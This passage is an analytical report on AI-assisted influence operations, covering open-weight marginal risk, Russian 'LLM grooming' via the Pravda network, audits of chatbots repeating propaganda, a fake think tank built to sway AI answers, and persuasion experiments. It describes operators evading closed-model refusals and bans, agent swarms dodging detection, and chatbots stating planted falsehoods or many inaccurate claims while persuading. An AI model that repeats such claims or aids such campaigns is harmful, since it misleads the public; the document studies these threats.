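OpenAI and Anthropic choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. No company can report the operations it failed to notice, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from these documents. Once an operation's content leaves Claude, Anthropic has to rely on public evidence for what happened next.

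The companies also have their own interests. OpenAI depends on new data centres, and its June report links criticism of data centres to a foreign government. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) points out that the campaign used true information. OpenAI calls the underlying debate legitimate, and the covert accounts appear to have been real. But OpenAI might not have given such a small operation its own report if the operation had targeted another industry.

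*Cheap Tricks*, an outside study by the social media analysis company Graphika, found that some AI-enabled operations rely mainly on mass-produced, low-quality content that gets very little engagement. Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, had warned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* against reading too much into a single OpenAI report.

The selection also distorts any comparison between open and closed models. The developer of an open-weight model usually can't see what people do with it, so it has no takedowns to report. A long list of operations on ChatGPT and Claude therefore doesn't show that propagandists prefer closed models. OpenAI says that China's strategy for what it calls "cyber special operations" emphasises running Chinese open-weight models on local machines. It says it doesn't know why these two groups used an American service instead.

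### The marginal-risk framework

Judging a release by its marginal risk, as Eiras and colleagues propose, takes a method. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set one out in six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how much of the harm occurs without open models.
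3. Establish how well existing defences hold that risk back.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk that remains, compared with closed models and older technology.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions behind the answer.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" surveyed past work on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and biological weapons, and found that most studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. The paper argues that this explains much of the disagreement over open models, because researchers had examined different steps under different assumptions. This lack of evidence does not show that the risk is low. Some of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that release open models, including Meta and EleutherAI, which have an interest in the debate,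 as do the developers of closed models.

Text disinformation is a reasonable test of the framework. "AI-written lies" is too vague a threat to assess, so suppose a state pays a few dozen people to publish slanted articles and comments aimed at foreign voters, and they can afford a server.

The existing risk from such a team is high. Russia's Internet Research Agency took part in efforts to influence the 2016 American election, and in 2020 a related operation posed as an independent news outlet, both before chatbots were in common use. The existing risk also includes the use of closed models, since the French agency wrote its thousands of articles with one.

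Developers can refuse requests and ban accounts. The other existing defences come at publication, when platforms, editors and fact-checkers deal with what has been posted or submitted. Open weights remove only the developer's defences. X, for example, appears to have suspended a set of the China-linked accounts without help from OpenAI, and it could have done so whichever model had written their posts.

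The marginal risk of open models therefore depends on how much the developer's defences helped. The evidence from 2026 suggests that refusals only inconvenienced determined operators, and at least one ban may have come more than a year late. The information in the prompts was probably more useful than either, because it connected the Peruvian hoax to operators in Russia and showed what the China-linked teams knew about avoiding detection on Facebook. If these teams had used downloaded models, the public might have seen roughly the same posts but known much less about who was behind them.

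New defences would have to work without the developer's help. Platforms can look for coordination among accounts. An editor who checked that a new contributor was a real person might have stopped Bogus Bylines, whichever model its operators used.

For text alone, the marginal risk from open-weight models looks fairly low. This conclusion mainly assumes that writing was never the hard part of running an influence campaign. It is also tentative, because there is no count of campaigns that use open-weight models.

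### Is writing or distribution the bottleneck?

In March 2023 someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers, and many experts expected a wave of disinformation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the cost of producing lies was not what limited influence operations, a point they credited to the philosopher Seth Lazar. They knew of no documented malicious use of such models outside a research study, and said that if no reports appeared over the next few months, people should rethink the risk.

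The result was mixed because malicious use did appear about six months later, when DC Weekly adopted AI, but it involved OpenAI's closed model. CopyCop apparently moved to Llama afterwards.

Ben Nimmo, who investigated influence operations for OpenAI, said an operation will struggle without "distribution systems" that put content before people credibly (Michigan Public, 2024). OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the operations the company had stopped up to then had gained no significant audience from its services.

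Some invented numbers show why this matters for open weights. Suppose a campaign takes 1,000 hours of work, with 200 spent on writing and 800 on building accounts, winning over editors and courting influencers. A closed model that sometimes refuses, and whose provider sometimes locks the operators out, might cut the writing to 40 hours. An altered open-weight model that never refuses might cut it to 20. Both save substantial time, but the open model saves only 20 hours more than the closed one, or 2% of the original work.

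The cases from 2026 mostly fit this picture. Anthropic found that material had the widest genuine reach when state media distributed it by radio, satellite and television. In August OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes as a self-styled "expert community" in Israel. The operators used ChatGPT for posts that sent people to the institute's website, but the website itself did not contain text from OpenAI's models, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.

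The operators of Bogus Bylines had no broadcaster, and they got distribution by writing well enough for editors to accept their articles. If Linvill is right about what AI did for them, better writing got them an audience, which weakens the argument's distinction between writing and distribution.

### No monitoring, no recall, removable safeguards

Seger and colleagues warned that users of open weights escape monitoring and can train away the safeguards, and that the developer can't recall the model. Kapoor and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to open models, accept all three points.

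Each point has a partial reply. Many people run open-weight models through cloud services, and companies that specialise in hosting them know which models their customers use, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with those hosts. That would not cover an operation like CopyCop, which appears to run its own servers. Some developers of closed models also let customers train them further, which can weaken refusals too. The operators in the 2026 reports got around closed models' restrictions with VPNs, milder wording and new accounts, and one man in Bangladesh went through 29 Claude accounts.

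The lack of recall is the most serious of the three. A developer can publish private weights later, but it can't take them back once they are out. This should count for more when less is known about the risk, because a mistake can't be corrected. Restricting access doesn't always keep the choice open, though, as when LLaMA leaked about a week after Meta announced it.

A model also stays useful for disinformation for years after its training ends, because when it rewrites today's news, it takes the facts from the article it is given. A small Llama model whose knowledge stopped in 2023 seems to have been enough for CopyCop in 2025.

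However, one developer's restraint achieves little if an equally good model is already online. This is a fair point about any single release, but reasoning from marginal risk has a weakness. If people compare each new model with those already available, the added risk can look negligible every time while the total keeps growing. Kapoor and colleagues reduce this problem somewhat by comparing open models with closed ones and with older technology, but closed models also improve, which raises the baseline.

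The other standard reply is that platforms can act against influence campaigns where the content is distributed. This works best against networks of fake accounts, which were the least effective part of the operations OpenAI described in October. A platform has no obvious reason to remove an article that a real outlet chose to publish, or a study that a researcher did in good faith.

### Does the 2024 reasoning still hold?

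Open-weight models have improved a great deal since Kapoor and colleagues wrote, and by Raschka's measure the best now trail the best closed models by only about three months. This makes little difference to propaganda, because models could already write it well enough in 2023. It matters more for tasks that only recent models can do, because a closed developer's safeguards now limit misuse of a new ability for perhaps three months before a model with a similar ability is free to download.

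The important new ability is acting as an agent, which means using software to carry out a series of steps instead of just answering a question. Agents can run accounts as well as write for them. Researchers call a large group of agents an AI swarm when each one keeps its own persona and memory, and they work towards a common goal and adjust to how people respond. A swarm would also distribute content, which is the difficult part according to the 2024 argument.

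Anthropic describes several operations that were partly automated. The Bangladeshi operator's software called Claude in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. A second script queued the finished videos on YouTube up to a month ahead, so the operation needed little human attention. The Malaysian platform belonged to a Turkish technology company that sold influence as a service. The platform "warmed up" fake accounts to look real before use, renewed their internet addresses, and had a setting for how many artificial views each target should get. It also used census data and millions of voter records to target each of Malaysia's 222 constituencies.

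An Iranian exile operation, aligned with the opposition group MEK, came closer to replacing human contact. It used a shared AI agent to impersonate real people and recruit inside Iran. Anthropic's investigators also saw someone clone an activist's account to hold live conversations with the activist's contacts. In their 2023 post, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the biggest threat from language models was probably personalised conversation rather than cheaper text. That point now looks more important than their argument about costs.

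Agents could also make coordination harder to spot by varying their wording and timing. The French network was exposed when its sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Without such clues, platforms would have to look for subtler signs, such as shared servers or accounts all created within the same few weeks.

This could change the calculation for the 1,000-hour campaign. If agents could do half of the 800 hours of distribution, and closed developers caught most of the operators who tried it, the open model's advantage would rise from 20 hours to about 420. Closed developers may well be better at catching this kind of misuse than slanted prose, because a request to manage a thousand accounts and avoid detection is much harder to mistake for ordinary editing. With a downloaded model, the same operator would only have to avoid being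 caught by the platforms.

The automated networks have not reached many people so far. The Malaysian platform's dashboards recorded millions of views for one official, but the platform was built to manufacture views, and Anthropic couldn't verify the figures. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns but leaves open whether the campaigns change public opinion. Anthropic attributes some of the low reach to its own early bans. Early bans can't fully explain the French network's low reach, since it had already published thousands of articles, but they may have limited other networks. If so, the record from closed models understates what an operator could achieve on an open one, with no supplier to stop the work.

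## The Pravda network and what chatbots repeat

An influence operation that can't attract readers could try to reach chatbot users by planting stories for chatbots to repeat, which would require neither fake accounts nor a sympathetic editor. Some researchers think the Pravda network, a group of Russian websites, exists largely for this purpose. Others think its stories reach chatbots mainly because more reliable sources haven't covered the same topics. Several teams have measured how often chatbots repeat such claims, with results ranging from 5% to 71%.

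### What the network publishes

The Pravda network (*pravda* is Russian for "truth"), also called Portal Kombat, is the network that Recorded Future compared with CopyCop. It launched in April 2022, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian news outlet. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes a network of about 150 sites that publishes tens of thousands of articles a week. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which sells ratings of news sites and tracks false claims. The sites copy and translate material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and similar sources, and produce no original reporting.

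The network became widely known in March 2025, when Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported NewsGuard's audit of ten chatbots. They put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024 and wrote that this material now appeared in the outputs of Western AI systems. But nobody outside the AI companies knows how many of those articles ended up in training data or were ever retrieved by a chatbot.

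The evidence that the network's operators are deliberately targeting chatbots is also indirect. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, named the tactic LLM grooming, and the network's huge volume of mostly unoriginal content fits it. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, who told an audience in Moscow that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". That shows a Russian propagandist had the idea, but Dougan is connected with a different network, CopyCop.

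### Grooming and data voids

Grooming through training data takes months, and the model then repeats the planted claim with no source to cite, perhaps until the developer trains a new model. Grooming through retrieval can work within days of a page's publication. The chatbot's answer often links to the page, and the effect ends once the page drops out of the search results.

There is good evidence that governments can influence models through training data, though not by the Pravda network's methods. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* of how state control of the media affects language models. Models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English, and the researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. However, a government that controls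 a country's press supplies much of the text in that country's language, which a few hundred websites can't do in English.

The rival explanation is that chatbots run into data voids. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, argue that a chatbot passes on a Kremlin falsehood only when someone asks a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards fail. They tested this by asking four chatbots three kinds of question. Three questions covered familiar claims that reputable outlets had debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Five came from NewsGuard's audit, and another five closely matched obscure stories from the network, such as one about 13 Pentagon-supervised laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia.

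All 34 answers that cited the network were responses to the narrow questions, 14 to NewsGuard's and 20 to the researchers' own. They reasoned that if grooming had worked, links to the network would have appeared in answers to all three kinds of question.

This is good evidence about where the network's pages surface, but weaker evidence about why someone put them there. A network that copies everything will show up where it has no competition, whether or not its operators planned that. Alyukov and colleagues reply that operators who wanted to exploit data voids would concentrate on niche topics, whereas this network copies material regardless of how well the Western press covers it. That argument is less convincing because copying another thousand articles costs almost nothing, so the operators have little reason to be selective.

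Propagandists can also create a data void. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Denmark's military denied having any such instructor. Because the instructor was invented, nobody had written anything accurate about him, and Sadeghi found several chatbots repeating the story. The two explanations are compatible in cases like this, since "grooming" describes what the propagandist did and "data void" describes why it worked.

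Another finding by Alyukov and colleagues fits neither explanation very well. Chatbots confirmed a false claim in 21 answers, but only four of those linked to the Pravda network as support. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, while nearly all the links to the network came from Microsoft's Copilot. Most of the false answers must therefore have come from somewhere else, such as other websites, the training data or the model's invention. The researchers couldn't rule out invention, but they thought it unlikely because several chatbots made the same mistakes and none made up web addresses.

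### Four audits compared

For its audit, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, putting each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. That produced 450 responses. ITC.ua (2025), a Ukrainian technology site, gives the full breakdown in percentages, which correspond to 151 responses that repeated the claim, 217 that debunked it and 82 that gave no answer.

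For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to ask chatbots about 15 more recent claims from Russia, China and Iran, once neutrally and once as though the claim were true. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models only on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely mention.

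| Audit | Questions | Answers | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 claims, each in neutral, leading and malicious form | 450 from 10 chatbots | Repeating the claim | 33.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions | 416 from 4 chatbots | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| NPR, August 2026 | 15 claims, each in neutral and leading form | 180 from 6 chatbots | Anything short of a full debunking | About 25% |
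| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Questions about known data voids | 128 from each of 2 models | Repeating the claim, with or without a warning | 71% for Mistral Large, 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 |

The four audits used different questions and chatbots, and each counted something different, so the last column doesn't establish a trend.

### How the coding rule changes the figure

The Global Disinformation Index's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim and warned about it. It also reports what share of the repeating answers presented the claim as true, which was 48% for Mistral and 28% for Claude. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all answers that presented the claim as true:

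Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 = 0.34

Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 = 0.20

Two models that look equally bad at about 70% had rates of 34% and 20% for the more serious failure. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral did so in 20%.

One of Claude's answers shows how much the results depend on the scoring rule. Russian state media had falsely reported that Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village, and the researchers asked Claude whether it had. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry, then added that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could find no independent confirmation. The Global Disinformation Index counts this as repeating the claim. Alyukov and colleagues would probably count it as not confirming it. NPR's rule would probably class it as "muddled", which counts as a failure, because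 Claude examined the sourcing but never gave a direct answer. Still, it seems a fairly good answer for a battlefield claim that nobody has independently checked.

NewsGuard's own results are hard to compare with each other for the same reason. NewsGuard did publish its coding rule for a June 2024 audit of claims from the network behind DC Weekly. Of 570 answers, 152 stated a falsehood outright and 29 repeated it with a disclaimer. NewsGuard counted both, which gave a rate of 31.75%. Counting only the answers without a disclaimer would have given 26.7%.

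NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) then reported that chatbots had failed to counter the Pravda network's claims 24% of the time. That figure includes answers in which the chatbot failed to respond, while the 33% from March does not. Including them would raise the March figure to about 52% (33.6% plus 18.2%). If the questions were equally hard, the failure rate more than halved in two months.

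In July 2026, the think tank Demos analysed 3,000 chatbot answers about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported the claims, and another 31% used them without saying where they came from. The failure rate is therefore about 17% or about 48%, depending on whether using the claims without disclosing their source counts as a failure.

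A chatbot's answer should not get full credit just for including a warning. NPR describes an answer in which Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The note that official confirmation was missing came only in the sixth paragraph, so a reader who stopped after the first would see only the falsehood. Morgan Wack, first author of the DC Weekly study, told NPR that a caveat so far down may not excuse much.

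### How the questions change it

The way a question is asked also affects how often chatbots cite Russian state-linked sources. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, found that about 18% of answers cited one (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). According to Odessa Journal's summary, the share was just over 10% for neutral questions and about 25% for malicious ones.

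NewsGuard's 33% figure combines results from these types of question. A chatbot that writes propaganda for someone who asks for it has failed to refuse, which is a different fault from misleading someone who asked in good faith. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain questions and told the chatbot to begin with "yes" or "no", which makes a clear denial easier. They also ran their test on April 22, 2025, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its results, so developers had time to correct some of the answers.

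Chatbots also repeat disinformation more in some languages than in others. When NewsGuard tested chatbots in seven languages in January 2025, the chatbots confirmed false claims in slightly over a quarter of 2,100 answers, according to DW. Sadeghi reports that they did worst in Russian, Chinese and Spanish. Sadeghi also cites tests by the *Times* and a Nordic research centre in which chatbots were especially likely to cite the Pravda network in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. The data void explanation would predict this, because reliable sources are scarcer in those languages.

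The largest study so far, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), supports the lower estimates. It used an automated system to turn Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news reports about Ukraine into 6,000 questions, then put each question to five models about three times, collecting nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of answers to the questions taken from propaganda agreed with the Kremlin's narrative, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that did present the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

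This doesn't contradict the Global Disinformation Index's findings, because an average over thousands of questions can hide a few very bad topics. Suppose a model presents a false claim as true in 30% of its answers about data voids and 3% of its answers about everything else. If one question in twenty is about a data void, the overall rate is about 4%. In the small audits, by contrast, a few bad topics can dominate the average. The Global Disinformation Index asked its Volnoye question eight times, and if it did the same with the rest, its 128 answers per model cover only 16 questions.

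Auditors have to ask a question more than once to tell whether a chatbot repeats an error consistently or makes it only occasionally. Mistral's eight replies about Volnoye ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. Alyukov and colleagues found less variation in most of the chatbots they tested. Three gave inconsistent answers to the same question 3–4% of the time, and Gemini did so 17% of the time.

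### Are chatbots worse than searching?

People who don't ask a chatbot will often use a search engine instead, so a chatbot's failure rate should be compared with a search engine's. Of the four audits, only NPR's experiment did this. For this comparison, it counted a chatbot as failing only if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all, and a search engine as failing if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots did better than the search engines on that measure.

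The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either. Google's summaries debunked the false claims most of the time, but Microsoft Bing's usually did not. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result rests on fewer than 15 summaries. The summaries may matter more to the public than chatbots do, because they appear whether or not someone has chosen to consult an AI. Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and that some of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links.

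### Blocking sites and filling gaps

The Global Disinformation Index tested whether blocking the Pravda network's pages would reduce false answers from Claude, using a list of 191 sites. Without the list, the sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it for only one. But Claude agreed with the false claim in 10 of the 34 answers without the list and in 13 with it. The sample is too small to show that blocking is useless. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from a fall in agreement of around ten percentage points to a rise of around thirty.

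There is good reason, however, to expect that removing the network's pages would have only a small effect. The network copies its stories, so the originals and the other copies would stay online. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing the network but still repeated the same claims from other Russian propaganda sites. The operators also keep adding new domains.

How a model handles a bad source may matter more than whether it sees one. In the Global Disinformation Index's test, Claude read more Russian state-aligned sites than Mistral did but presented fewer of their claims as true. Sources still matter, though. NPR found more state-aligned sources in the answers where Claude failed than in those where it succeeded.

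Another remedy is to publish accurate information on topics that lack reliable sources. Wack told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources abound and reliable ones are scarce, and that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. But this doesn't always work, at least in the short term. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after the charity published its fact-checks.

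Reliable publishers also make some of their work unavailable to chatbots. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, points out that leading newspapers in democratic countries usually charge for access or block AI crawlers, while Russian, Chinese, Turkish and Qatari state media are free. Newspapers have good commercial reasons to do this, but it leaves propagandists with less competition.

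### The Hanover Institute

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that looks like an American think tank, is clearer evidence of an attempt to influence AI answers. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) reports that the site published 124 reports totalling more than 560,000 words between August 6 and 14, 2026. The site lists no staff or address, and the institute doesn't appear to exist as a legal entity anywhere. All but one of the headlines open with a question someone might type into a chatbot, such as whether Israel is committing genocide in Gaza.

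A New York production company, Piro, made the site for the Israeli government's advertising agency. American law requires companies that work for foreign governments to disclose it publicly, so Piro filed the site with the Justice Department, and every page carries a notice at the bottom. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* found invoices worth $1 million in the filings and a file on the site that helps language models read it. Piro advertises a service that creates "content engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026), though Piro didn't state in its filing that influencing AI is the purpose of its work for Israel.

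The contract for an earlier part of the same Israeli campaign was more explicit, promising websites that would "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a firm run by Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager, created the sites, and that most of them averaged a few hundred visitors a month. No comparable document has come to light for the Pravda network.

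It is less clear that the Hanover Institute publishes disinformation in the sense of false claims. Its reports cite real sources, including the World Bank and Amnesty International, and at least one report contradicts a theory that Israel's prime minister has promoted. Piro's co-founder says the firm's job is to put accurate, sourced facts on the record. The misleading parts are the site's identity and its selection of facts. The *Guardian* found that 88 reports cited one study of antisemitic Facebook comments a total of 454 times, and some of those reports were on subjects as remote as land registration. An audit that checks answers against a list of false claims could miss this kind of influence.

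There is little evidence yet of what the site achieved. When the *Guardian* asked ChatGPT for the institute's latest research, ChatGPT linked to four reports but warned of controversy over who funds the institute. That is reassuring only for people who already know the institute's name, because someone who asks about food supplies in Gaza might get its wording without the notice from the bottom of the page.

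Its effect on training data is also unknown. Pages from seven of the sites by Parscale's firm appeared 294 times in the July index of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use for training. That is a tiny part of the archive, which holds billions of pages. The Hanover Institute started too late to be in the July index. Anyone can search Common Crawl to find out which sites could have entered a model's training data, but outsiders can't see what a developer filtered out afterwards.

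### Should auditors publish their questions?

Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts or its coding scheme, used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and didn't separate claims that chatbots repeated from claims they flagged as disinformation. They published all 13 of their own questions and the materials needed to repeat their study, so readers can see that their 5% figure comes from a few plain questions and decide how much weight to give it.

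NewsGuard has a financial interest in both secrecy and alarming results. It draws its questions from a proprietary database of false claims, and it sells AI companies a product called FAILSafe, which supplies data for debunking such claims. It offered the results for named chatbots in its May 2025 audit only to people who worked at AI companies. This doesn't make its figures wrong, and NPR's experiment, in which the chatbots did fairly well, also used claims and fact-checks from NewsGuard.

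There is also a legitimate reason for keeping questions secret. A developer can correct its answers to a published list without making the model better at handling the next falsehood. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing had failed, those questions stopped producing an AI summary. Google said it had already updated some responses. Anyone who repeated the test with the same questions would probably find an improvement, but would learn little about how the chatbots handle new claims.

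But this argument supports withholding only the current questions. An auditor can publish the coding rule immediately, because the only way a developer can tune a model to a rule against presenting falsehoods as true is to make it stop doing so. The auditor can also publish old questions once it has replaced them, and let an independent researcher check the current ones in confidence. Greene and Shapiro's system also addresses the problem by generating questions from recent propaganda and news, so they can explain how it works and still ask new questions each time.

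### What the companies could reveal

Better audits would still not establish where a false answer came from, and only the AI companies can supply that information. The links in an answer help, but they are incomplete. The Global Disinformation Index found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to work out the sources from the text of the answers.

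Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* (2026) goes further by publishing the search results saved with each answer. Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and for none of the 98 matching answers in English. Policy Genome acknowledges that a saved result doesn't prove the model read or used the page. A developer's logs could show which pages the system passed to the model. If an answer contained a planted claim that was in none of those pages, the model either learned it in training or made it up, and the training data would be the place to check.

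The other unknown is how often people ask these questions. Suppose users ask a chatbot a billion questions a day, and it presents a planted claim as true in 20% of its answers about data voids. It would give 20,000 misleading answers a day if one question in ten thousand were about a data void, but only 20 if one in ten million were. Audits can't show which rate is closer to the real one, because auditors choose their own questions. Alyukov and colleagues ask companies for aggregated data on how people use chatbots, which could show how common these questions are without exposing anyone's conversations. It would also test Google's claim that questions like NPR's are rare.

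## Persuasion in experiments and harm in fact-checkers' records

Audits can measure how often a chatbot repeats a falsehood, but not whether readers believe it. To test belief, researchers run experiments in which randomly chosen people read or discuss something an AI wrote and others don't. The effects are often large. Serious harm from AI-made falsehoods outside these experiments has been much harder to prove, and researchers disagree about whether the harm is small or just hard to measure.

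### Early evidence from written propaganda

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared AI-written articles with propaganda from real campaigns. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults, using six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Russia or Iran. For each article, they gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, a sentence or two of the original and articles on other subjects as examples of style, and it wrote three new versions.

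Among people who had read nothing on the subject, 24.4% agreed with an article's main claim. Agreement was 43.5% among those who read a GPT-3 version and 47.4% among those who read the original. Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles never made the intended claim, and without them the difference between the GPT-3 and original versions was no longer statistically significant. When someone fluent in English improved the instructions and picked the best of the three GPT-3 versions, agreement reached 52.7%.

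The rise of about 20 percentage points may be less alarming than it sounds, because some of the claims were obscure. One was that Saudi Arabia had committed money to the wall on the US–Mexico border. Many respondents probably had no opinion on this until they read the article, and they answered soon afterwards. Later models write much better than GPT-3, so the exact figures are out of date. The comparison with human propaganda has held up better, since the DC Weekly survey also found that AI text persuaded readers about as well as the text it replaced.

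### Chatbots that argue

A chatbot can also answer objections, which an article can't. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models between December 2024 and May 2025. The conversations covered 707 issues, balanced between left and right. Each participant rated a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

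The conversations moved the average opinion rating by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. These figures are not the percentage of people who changed sides, since someone who moves from 30 to 39 still disagrees with the statement.

In two comparisons, talking to a model was 41% and 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. When the researchers followed up a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. If the same share of the 9.4-point average lasted, 3.4 to 3.9 points would be left.

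Voters' views of candidates may be harder to change than their views on policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on the 2024 American presidential contest in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

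Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what makes a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Using a reward model to pick the most persuasive reply (Llama models) | 2.3 |
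| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

The last row is surprising because many people had feared that AI would persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. Open weights helped produce the result in the first row. The researchers isolated the effect of scale by giving a set of open-weight models identical post-training. Among models that developers had post-trained with their own undisclosed methods, the researchers found no reliable link between scale and persuasiveness.

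### More facts, and more false ones

The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. It compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and the models outperformed the debaters by 4.6 points. The models wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had practised against the AI disappeared.

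Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the 2025 experiments, after testing its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the newer GPT-4o had instructions to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Conversations with the most persuasive combinations of model and method contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16%. That works out to between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation in the most persuasive conditions and about one in an average conversation.

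This doesn't show that the false claims persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, though this test is weak because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. They also found no link between persuasion and the number of false claims after controlling for the total number of claims. The simplest reading is that a model pushed to produce many facts gets more of them wrong, and listeners don't notice.

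Chatbots' ability to persuade can also correct false beliefs. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues cites earlier experiments in which chatbots persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs and others in which chatbots persuaded people to reject them. So the effect on public knowledge depends on who deploys the chatbot and why.

However, correcting a false belief may not change much else. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a sceptical review of AI's role in elections, cites research in which fact-checks reliably reduced false beliefs but hardly affected how people felt about politicians or intended to vote. Coming to believe something false may have just as little effect on those attitudes and intentions.

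### How a small open-weight model caught up

The 2025 experiments included Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model about the size of the model CopyCop apparently runs. It moved opinions by about 6 points at first and about 9 after the researchers added a reward model, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. According to Kobi Hackenburg in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), the finding shows that "very small, widely-available models" can match "massive, proprietary AI systems".

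That summary omits that the gain came from using a second model to select the small model's replies. At each turn, the small model drafted at least 12 replies, and a reward model chose the one most likely to persuade. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations. This method left the small model's weights unchanged. The researchers also tried training the small model itself on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations, but that didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

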